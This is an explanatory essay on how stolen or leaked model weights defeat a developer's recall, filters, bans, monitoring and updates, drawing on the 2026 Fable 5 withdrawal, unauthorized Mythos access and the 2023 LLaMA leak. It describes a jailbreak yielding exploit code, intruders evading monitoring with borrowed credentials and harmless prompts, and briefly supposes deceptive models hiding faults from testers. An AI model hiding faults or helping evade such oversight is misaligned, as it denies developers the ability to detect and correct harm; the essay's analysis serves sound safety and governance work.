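# How theft or leakage of AI model weights removes several correction options at once

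## What can a developer correct while it alone holds the weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and its developer stores them as files. Anyone who has those files and enough hardware can run the model. Training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) takes months and a great deal of money, but copying the files does not.

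Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most companies with the strongest models keep the weights private and sell access instead. After release, such a company can still ban a user, add a filter, slow the service down or withdraw the model from everyone. Its correction options are actions like these, which limit, repair or end the use of a model after someone finds a fault in it.

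The developer's correction options all depend on nobody else having the weights. If a thief copies the weights, or a partner who was allowed to hold them leaks them, those options stop working on the escaped copy at once. How much the developer loses depends on what it could do beforehand.

### Running a model on a server

People who use ChatGPT or Claude never receive the weights. Their request travels to a data centre, where specialised chips hold the weights in memory, compute an answer a fragment of a word at a time, and send it back. Businesses reach the same machines through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Sometimes the machines belong to a cloud company, such as Amazon, that hosts the model for the developer. The developer still has sole control as long as the host has to follow the developer's instructions and nobody else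 holds the weights.

Since every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can intervene at several points. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company trains the model to refuse certain requests. Classifiers, which are automated checks for misuse, then examine the output as the model produces it. If a classifier flags a higher-risk case, the system may pause while a larger model reviews the whole conversation, and OpenAI withholds the answer if it fails that review. OpenAI may also check the account's other conversations for a pattern of flagged activity. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. The other safeguards are software and procedures around the model, which OpenAI can change without retraining anything and without the user's cooperation.

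A developer needs such options because testing before release misses some risks. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons. The tools for assessing risk are immature. Some dangers appear only when a model meets other systems or people determined to misuse it, and some harms take time to develop. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A model can also become more dangerous after release with no change to its weights, when users find better ways of prompting it or connect it to new tools.

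### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's options into five groups, which it can combine and can trigger either by hand or automatically.

A developer that alone holds the weights can limit who uses the model, either by blocking particular people or groups or by admitting only those on an approved list. IT Brief UK reported that, at the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it was taking extra steps to restrict high-risk entities and access from high-risk jurisdictions. An approved list also helps in an emergency, because the developer can keep serving users such as ambulance crews while cutting off everyone else. These limits are hard to enforce when the developer doesn't know who the users are. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, as O'Brien and colleagues note, but the developer may be unable to identify someone using another firm's app built on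 the model unless that firm checks its customers and shares the data.

A developer can also limit use of a model by capping prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications built on it. In February 2023, after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had given erratic and sometimes hostile replies in long conversations, the company capped it at five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. Most usage caps have nothing to do with safety, but they work the same way. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, for example, it let subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and gave no safety reason. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly prompt limit. This makes automated agents practical for the first time, because the old limit had stalled them a few minutes into each hour. Journalists then discover that one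 group has been using the agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved as safety-critical.

The third group, limits on capabilities, is the largest. A developer can reduce how much text a model can take into account, withdraw fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually far cheaper than the original training), restrict how independently the model acts, or filter its output. For example, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one instance wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it responded by training a better classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude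 Opus 4.8, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

O'Brien and colleagues also list the removal of dangerous capabilities in this group, with a reservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, steers a model away from dangerous output but does not delete the underlying ability. The difference may hardly matter to a customer who can use the model only through an API.

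Restrictions on use cases are looser. The developer can set a usage policy and penalise those who break it, offer a narrower version built for one job, or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other software. In June 2026, Anthropic sold one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, for use in defensive cybersecurity. Such restrictions depend heavily on knowing and trusting the customer, because the developer sees the requests but has to guess their purpose. OpenAI concedes that defensive and offensive security work can look alike at first.

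The last option is shutdown, which can mean pulling a model from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the files, or banning its return until an independent review approves it. Nuclear plants and stock exchanges have emergency stops for the same purpose. O'Brien and colleagues give two early examples from AI. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Galactica is the weaker example because Meta took down only the public demonstration. It had also released the weights, and those stayed available to researchers, so this was not a recall, which would remove a model from use everywhere it runs.

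O'Brien and colleagues doubt that companies will pull a model as readily once other businesses depend on it. Almost no businesses depended on Tay or Galactica when they were pulled. A shutdown can break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. They therefore advise developers to arrange fallback systems in advance and to reserve the right to impose corrections in their contracts.

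The toolkit is for models that people reach through an interface controlled by the developer or another upstream party, a condition the paper states in its abstract. For open-source models such as BLOOM and Llama 2, the paper calls the restrictions "largely unenforceable". Its first recommendation is that frontier developers keep control over access and take particular care where partners can reach the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) still starts from the same loss of control on publication, and looks for other chokepoints at which a government might act.

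### Staged rollout

A developer that expects to miss some faults can widen access to a model gradually and stop after any step. OpenAI made this method well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In February it announced the model but published only a version with 124 million, because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million in May and August, and the full model in November, after saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Irene Solaiman and colleagues described the reasoning that year in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The gaps between releases gave researchers time to study each version before the next.

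GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and its rollout differed from today's because OpenAI published weights at each stage. If a serious fault had turned up in the 774-million-parameter version in September, OpenAI could have held back the full model, but it could not have fixed or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI opened what it called a limited preview of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of trusted partners. According to The Stack, Bloomberg reported that there were 20 partners, with access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Throughout those 13 days the weights stayed on machines controlled by OpenAI or its host, so OpenAI could have narrowed access again as easily as it widened it.

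It is less clear how much the delay improved safety. OpenAI had not planned the delay, which the US government requested. The company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI used the preview to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could do their normal work without being blocked or delayed. The twenty hand-picked partners were a good sample for studying normal work but a poor one for studying misuse, because they were very unlikely to attack the system. To test the safeguards against misuse, OpenAI relied on testers it had asked to attack the system and on automated attacks that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours.

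### The withdrawal of June 2026

Two weeks before that preview, the US government had tested the most drastic correction in practice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) describes the government's recent dealings with AI developers as de facto licensing, under a framework the government has not published. Conner's longer article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, gives the order of events. An executive order of 2 June stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing of new AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models, three days after their release.

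The cause was the Amazon finding. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and a scramble inside the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

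Access to Fable 5 ended within hours of the government's order. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) could still use the model at 9:01 that evening, and he set a script to send it a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57, but at 9:59 the script received an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and recommending Opus 4.8. That was four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and some of that time presumably went on reading the letter and deciding how to comply. One user's log cannot establish when the last customer lost access, but it fits what Amazon told its customers. According to a copy of Amazon's notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), timed at 9:26, Anthropic had asked Amazon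 to revoke access for all users in all regions. Amazon complied, as a host must if the developer is to have sole control.

A developer can restrict users only as precisely as it can identify them. Fortune (2026) reported that the government barred foreign nationals from the two models, whether they lived abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. American citizens could lawfully have kept using the models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's older models remained available.

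On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had built the new classifier and government testers had examined it. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore access for customers of the cloud hosts as quickly as possible. Anthropic had kept the weights throughout, so it didn't have to rebuild the models.

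Anthropic considered the action unjustified. It called the bypass narrow and said that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. It argued that recalling a product on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry if the government applied the standard to everyone. It did accept that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on presidential power.

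Even if Anthropic is right about all of this, one can still conclude that the recall worked. New requests stopped within an evening, both on Anthropic's own service and on a host's, although no recall could take back the answers people had already received. The episode does not settle O'Brien and colleagues' worry about companies' willingness to act, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order and did so three days after launch, before many customers had time to build the models into their work.

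### The one-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity must get a sufficiently dangerous AI right on the first critical try, because a failure at that level would leave nobody to learn from it. Engineers can usually build something, watch it fail and build it better. A developer that alone holds the weights can keep working this way for longer, because it can withdraw a faulty model and fix it. In June 2026 outsiders found a fault in a model already on the market, and within three weeks Anthropic had withdrawn the model, repaired its safeguards and released it again. Even if the weights are perfectly secure, this works only if the fault comes to light before the damage is irreversible, which might not happen if a model hides its faults from testers.

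## Why does one stolen copy defeat several corrections at once?

One theft of a model's weights can remove several layers of protection together, because they all require the developer to have sole control of the weights. While it has that control, the developer can ban users if a filter fails and withdraw the model if the bans fail. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards through one shared cause a common-mode or common-cause failure.

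Engineers worry about failures with a shared cause because they rely heavily on redundancy to make systems safe. Suppose a backup pump fails one time in a hundred when it is needed. Three such pumps will all fail only one time in a million, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. But if all three draw power from the same cable, cutting that cable stops them all.

The March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant followed this pattern. Laura Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recounts that the reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The power lines collapsed, but the plant responded as designed. Then the tsunami came over the protective walls and flooded the backup diesel generators, some of the batteries that could have replaced them, and systems the operators used to monitor the reactors.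 Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. Gustavo Caruso, a safety director at the IAEA, described the tsunami as "bypassing several safety layers".

The generator room was closer to sea level than those at other Japanese plants, so one more generator in that room would probably have flooded too. The IAEA later recommended that layers of defence be independent and diverse as well as redundant, according to *IAEA Fukushima Report*, SONE's summary of the agency's findings.

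Reliability engineers often estimate the danger with the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. The rest come from faults of its own. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software company's help page, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs. If β is 10% for the three pumps described earlier, each with a 0.01 chance of failing, the common cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and stops all three. The system then fails one time in a thousand instead of one in a million, even though 90% of each pump's failures are still independent of the other pumps. The basic model leaves out the chance of three separate breakdowns at the same moment because it is so small by comparison.

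The assumption that one event disables everything in a group fits the theft of model weights better than it fits machinery, because each of the developer's main correction options includes a step that only works on machines the developer controls. For machinery, the assumption is often too pessimistic; at Fukushima, for example, the water reached only some of the batteries.

### What each option depends on

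A recall works if everyone who runs the model will stop when the developer tells them to. Amazon stopped when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. A thief has no reason to comply, and the developer may not know who the thief is or where the copy runs. Destroying the model files, the most drastic kind of shutdown O'Brien and colleagues list, would eliminate only the developer's copies.

In a staged rollout, the developer decides who gets the model next. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* counts 12 launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 other organisations. The plan was to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything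 similar. Anyone who stole the weights in the first week would have the whole model and could pass it on to people the developer never meant to admit. If the partners then found a serious fault, the developer could cancel the next stage of its rollout, but that would not keep the model from the thief or from anyone the thief had shared it with.

Filters work only if they sit between the model and the user, and developers themselves sometimes run a model without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's models ran without the cyber safeguards of its released models during cybersecurity evaluations, and that this is standard for such tests. A thief can also run a model without filters, and would have no reason to switch on a filter stolen along with the weights. The classifier that Anthropic used to repair Fable 5 would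 block nothing on a stolen copy that ran without it. A stolen copy does keep the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but further training can remove them.

Bans work because each user needs an account or some other permission from the developer, who can therefore decide access user by user. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to the preview in June after the US order had shut down other versions. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Someone who runs a stolen copy needs no account and can share the copy with people the developer has banned, so one theft could undo many bans.

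A developer can monitor usage only if the prompts pass through its machines. A thief runs the stolen copy elsewhere, so the developer has no record of the prompts. This also affects the other options, because the developer has to know about a problem before it can respond. O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and they want the developer to update its understanding of the threats based on how the model is used. If someone discovers a dangerous new use for a stolen copy, the developer may hear of it only after the harm has become public.

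The last option is to update the model. On a server, the developer simply replaces the file, and everyone's next request goes to the new version. A stolen copy stays at the version the thief took. If the developer discovers a hidden fault a year later, it can retrain the model for its own customers, but the stolen copy keeps the fault. The thief may fine-tune the copy, but the developer can't control how it changes.

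The table sets out these dependencies, together with what the developer can still do on its own service.

| Correction option | Step that needs sole control | Effect on a stolen copy | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Everyone running the model stops when told | None; the thief can keep running it | Withdraw the model from its own customers |
| Staged rollout | The developer chooses who gets access next | None; the thief has the full model at once | Delay or cancel its own next stage |
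| Filters | Requests and answers pass through the developer's checks | None, unless the thief chooses to run them | Strengthen the checks for its own customers |
| Bans | Users need the developer's permission | None; the thief needs no account | Close any accounts the thief has on its service |
| Usage monitoring | Requests leave a record with the developer | None; the developer sees no requests | Watch its own service for signs of attack |
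| Model updates | The developer replaces the file that everyone uses | None; the copy stays at the version taken | Update the model for everyone else |

### An illustration in numbers

The following example uses invented figures to show how much a shared cause can matter. Nuclear engineers can estimate common causes from decades of operating records, but AI developers have no comparable records of weight theft.

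Suppose a developer relies on recall, filters and bans, and each has a 0.1 chance of failing in a given year from a separate cause. A host might ignore the recall, users might get past the filters, and a banned group might return under false names. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now add a 0.05 chance each year that someone steals the weights, which defeats all three at once. The chance that some copy of the model is beyond correction becomes

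0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095.

The 0.05 is the chance of a theft. The other term is the chance of a year without a theft in which all three options fail anyway. The total is about 51 times as high as before, and theft accounts for 98% of it. Each option now has a 0.145 chance of failing, and about a third of that comes from theft, so β in the beta-factor model is about one third.

The developer might add usage monitoring as a fourth option, again with a 0.1 chance of failing by itself. Since monitoring also needs sole control, the risk falls only to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0001) = 0.050095, a reduction of less than 2%. Even if none of the four options could fail by itself, the risk would still be 0.05.

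Even a mediocre option helps far more if it does not need sole control. One example might be repairing the software that the model could be used to attack, which helps no matter who is running the model. If this works half the time, whether or not anyone has stolen the weights, it halves the total to 0.025475. Halving the chance of theft would have nearly the same effect, bringing the total to 0.025975. In this example, the ordinary failures hardly matter until the yearly chance of theft falls to about 0.001.

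Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to alignment techniques, methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. They compare a single technique that has a 0.01 chance of failing with ten weaker ones that each have a 0.1 chance. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail together, which is ten times the single technique's chance of failing.

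Dung and Mai judged seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, to see how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap. One condition is that models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims. Another is that a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. Dung and Mai found that three techniques that are easy to add to current training methods share almost all of their weaknesses. These are reinforcement learning from human feedback, a variant in which an AI provides the feedback, and a method in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They trace much of this overlap to the standard training process that all three rely on. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

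These are the two researchers' own judgements about a small sample. They ran no new experiments and call the analysis exploratory. The arithmetic doesn't depend on those judgements, and neither does their advice that research should often favour a technique whose weaknesses differ from those of the others, even over a more reliable technique that tends to fail when the others do. In the example above, the option that works half the time beats monitoring for the same reason.

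Theft of weights is not one of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai study only techniques that aim to make a model safe through its training and design. They leave out monitoring and controls on use, but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in the study. Theft removes the developer's monitoring and controls on use, so any protection left in a stolen copy is in the weights. The developer probably put it there using those same techniques, which share many weaknesses.

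### Stolen access

People can also gain unauthorised access to a model without getting its weights, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This left the developer in a much better position than a theft of the weights would have.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using it regularly since that day. Bloomberg cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), that person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the forum worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group gained access using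 that member's credentials and some information from another company's data breach. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The group therefore seems to have gone unnoticed for about two weeks. The company referred to "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from journalists, though it may have suspected it earlier. It is also unclear when the access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote on 23 April in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group could still use the model, but attributed this to Bloomberg's report from two days earlier.

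Two of Anthropic's safeguards failed here, partly for the same reason. The group had the credentials of someone with legitimate access, which got it past the restriction to approved users and presumably also made its activity look less suspicious to anyone monitoring the model. The group also avoided requests about cybersecurity and asked for harmless things such as simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that it did this so Anthropic would not notice and shut off its access.

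That caution is some evidence that monitoring can restrain people even when it fails to catch them. If the group had had the weights on their own computers, they would have had no need to hide their prompts from Anthropic. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single unnamed source, and the members, who reportedly described themselves as curious, might have stuck to websites anyway.

Anthropic also still had nearly all of its correction options. It could cancel the contractor's credentials or cut off the vendor. It could look through whatever records it had of the group's requests, add a filter, or withdraw the preview from everyone. Any of these measures could affect the group because it depended on a service that Anthropic could change or switch off. There are no reports that the group had copied the weights.

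Some security specialists were not surprised that a restricted release had leaked. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, so a leak was "bound to happen". He also said that if a random online forum had got in, China must have done so already, but he gave no evidence. His point about numbers is stronger, because each partner adds employees and contractors whose credentials someone might misuse. But partners who use the model only through an API do not receive the weights, so a developer can admit many of them and keep sole control of the weights.

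The US government may have suspected another case of stolen access in June. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* linked the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to suspicions that a group with ties to China had accessed Mythos 5. In the same article, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, blamed a "jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic also understood the concern to be a jailbreak, of Fable 5, though it said the government's letter gave no details. If the suspicion about Mythos 5 was right, a shutdown was a suitable response to the stolen access because it locks out intruders along with everyone else, but it would not have stopped anyone from running stolen weights.

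### What the developer keeps after a theft

After a theft of weights, the developer can still correct its own service as well as before, but it cannot correct the model for the thief or the people the thief supplies. The figure of 0.05095 in the example does not show this, because it counts years with a theft together with years when all three options fail by themselves and the developer cannot correct the model for anyone.

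How much a stolen copy matters depends on the model's fault. If the model gives bad medical advice, the developer can fix the problem for nearly everyone who might follow the advice, and the stolen copy hardly matters. If the model can help someone build a biological weapon, a single copy may be enough if it reaches someone who wants to build one. The argument from common-mode failure therefore applies mainly to dangers that a few users can cause.

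Some correction options may still work after a theft but do less good. For example, companies use models like Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. If attackers stole the weights of such a model, a recall would take it away from these defenders but not from the attackers. The developer would then have good reason to give more defenders access instead.

A stolen model can also make it harder to protect models that haven't been stolen. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case in which one company's most powerful model leaks. People use it to write prompts that get past the filters on a second company's stronger model faster than that company can repair the filters. The stronger model starts giving out dangerous biological information, so the second company withdraws it. The company decides against keeping it available to approved customers because the leaked model could help attackers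 break into their accounts. The company then obtains the leaked model, uses it to train better defences, and restores the service.

The case is fictional, but a thief who held the weights of the model a developer was serving would be in an even better position. The thief could test any number of prompts on the copy without being seen, then use the successful ones on the live service. This would help against the refusals trained into the model, but less against the developer's filters, which the thief would still have to get past unless they had stolen those too.

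The stolen copy is frozen, which partly helps the developer. The thief can't get later versions without stealing again, so the copy falls behind as the developer's models improve. If the developer keeps old versions and can work out which one was stolen, it also has a file identical to the thief's. It can test that version for dangerous abilities and warn the people most at risk from them, which is a good reason not to destroy the files after a theft. If the thief fine-tunes the copy, the tests become a less reliable guide to what it can do, because the two files then differ.

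## What happened when Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023?

On 24 February 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public before. Meta tried to have copies taken down, and in July Meta itself published the next version of the model.

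### A week of restricted access

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, under a noncommercial licence. It gave preventing misuse as one reason, and the reception of Galactica three months earlier was probably another. When someone asked why LLaMA was less open, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the last time "people threw vitriol at our face" (Goldman, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, 2024).

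The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times as large. Because the LLaMA models were small, people could later run them on cheap hardware.

Meta lost sole control of the weights when the first approved researcher downloaded them. After that, it depended on every recipient to follow the licence. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) wrote that a leak was very likely because thousands of people had access and many people in technology consider it unjust for companies to hoard such models. To use invented figures, if each of 2,000 recipients independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With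 20 recipients, it would be about 2%.

The weights leaked as a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of the files to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the leak to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening in India, which would be 2 March, and gives the user's name as "llamanon". Someone then asked Meta to add the torrent link to its LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, saying this would save the company bandwidth. Meta never accepted the request, but anyone could read it, and Simon Willison recalled at AI Engineer's 2023 summit that people in practice got the weights from there.

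Meta would not tell The Verge whether the files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the official ones and found that they matched.

The leaker had also left a unique identifier in the torrent, which Meta could presumably have used to trace the leak. Analytics India Magazine saw no sign of action by Meta over the next few days. The leak was a poor test of whether traceable downloads deter people, since the leaker may not have known the identifier was there.

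### The takedowns

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described the next few hours in an interview he posted under his username, shawwn (2023). He began downloading the torrent and found that its files included the link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked and was much faster than the torrent because the models came directly from Meta's servers. Presser told everyone about it. Meta shut the link off within two hours, but by then he had the files. Ninety minutes later he had copied them to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads and changed his download script to fetch them from there. He assumed that thousands of people got the models this way.

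Meta closed that link faster than Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5, but this had little effect because Presser and everyone else who had downloaded LLaMA could keep using and copying it.

Meta then turned to the sites where people were posting copies, including Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reported in a notice titled *Legal issue(s)*, posted by osanseviero, that Meta wanted a hosted LLaMA demonstration removed as an unauthorised distribution of its property. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

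The largest known takedown came on 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a firm acting for the company asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository, llama-dl. The firm alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The takedown made the weights harder to find through GitHub, but it could not remove them from anyone's computer or stop people from sharing the torrent.

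Copies remain easy to find. In June 2026, Hugging Face still hosted the 7-billion-parameter model on a page called *llama-7b*, from an account named huggyllama, with 189,033 downloads in the previous month. Downloads don't equal users, since automated programs may fetch the same files repeatedly. The uploader asks that only people Meta has approved use the model, for example if they have lost their own copy. Another uploader, jeffwan, offers in *LLama 7B Hugging Face model* to delete the files if they violate a policy.

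These pages are weak evidence that recall is impossible. Meta could probably have them removed but seems to have stopped trying, and it had little reason to continue after it published a better model that July. The events of March are stronger evidence, because Meta was trying then and still could not get the weights back from people who already had them.

### From data centres to laptops

At first the hardware was an obstacle. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing requirements would be the main constraint on using LLaMA effectively, and that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. Analytics India Magazine reported that even the smallest version needed nearly 30 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor (GPU), far more than most home computers have. Within days, users had the smallest version running on a single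 consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3060, and one user ran it on an ordinary processor at several words a second.

On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It stores each weight less precisely, a technique called quantization. The smallest LLaMA has 6.74 billion weights, which take up about 27 gigabytes at four bytes each but only 3.4 gigabytes at four bits, or half a byte. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) gives the actual file size as about 4 gigabytes, and just under 8 for the 13-billion-weight model. Willison had both running on a laptop by 11 March. On 12 March someone ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, and on 13 March someone else ran it on a Pixel 6 phone. These were only demonstrations, since the phone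 needed 26 seconds to produce each fragment of a word.

Biderman was talking about the largest version, which most people still didn't have the hardware to run, though they could rent it. Presser noted that the 65-billion-parameter model ran on one A100, a data-centre chip that rented for about $2 an hour.

Other users improved the output without changing the weights. Early users had complained on Twitter that LLaMA wrote badly. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which made word choice too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. He changed the settings and judged the results close to GPT-3's. Meta could not have prevented this by correcting the model, because the improvement came from changing software that each user controlled.

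### Leaked copies and authorised copies

Much of the work that followed would have been possible without the leak. On 13 March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). They started with 175 human-written examples and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more for under $500. They then trained the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight A100s, at a cost of less than $100. The five student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's in 90 cases and the OpenAI model's in 89. The result was surprising for less than $600, though the test was small, the developers were the judges, and Alpaca also got the capital of Tanzania wrong.

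Taori and colleagues presumably had Meta's permission to use LLaMA. They followed its licence, published their training recipe and data, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

Vicuna, a chatbot released on 30 March, shows how approved and unofficial copies of LLaMA became mixed. To respect Meta's licence, its developers published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. The project's software, FastChat, added these differences to a copy of LLaMA that each user had to supply. The lawful way to get a copy was with Meta's approval, but a tutorial called *Getting Vicuna Weights* directed readers to download LLaMA from an unofficial page on Hugging Face. In June the developers published Vicuna's complete weights instead.

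| Project | Date in 2023 | What it did | Which LLaMA weights it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presser's mirror | Early March | Let anyone download all four models | Leaked |
| llama.cpp | 10 March | Ran LLaMA on ordinary computers | None included; it worked with any copy |
| Alpaca | 13 March | Followed instructions | Apparently authorised |
| BasedGPT | March | Answered users on the chat service Discord | Authorised, according to its maker |
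| Vicuna | 30 March | Held conversations | Apparently authorised for development; users supplied their own copy, sometimes an unofficial one |

Many smaller projects are impossible to sort this way. Replicate, a company that runs AI models for customers, listed one week's projects in *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023), including a one-line installer, a version in another programming language, and a model fine-tuned to talk like Homer Simpson. Most worked equally well with a leaked or an authorised copy. Developers might have written some of them even if only authorised researchers had the weights, but the leak gave them a much larger audience.

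### Meta's defence and the senators' letter

A Meta spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, Fortune, 2023) reported that Meta would not give up open research. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to restrict the model had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

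Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the result was worse than either releasing the model openly or keeping it secret. He told CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that the model was still fairly closed to the public but accessible to any malicious actor who looked for it. People who respected the licence still had to apply for access and wait.

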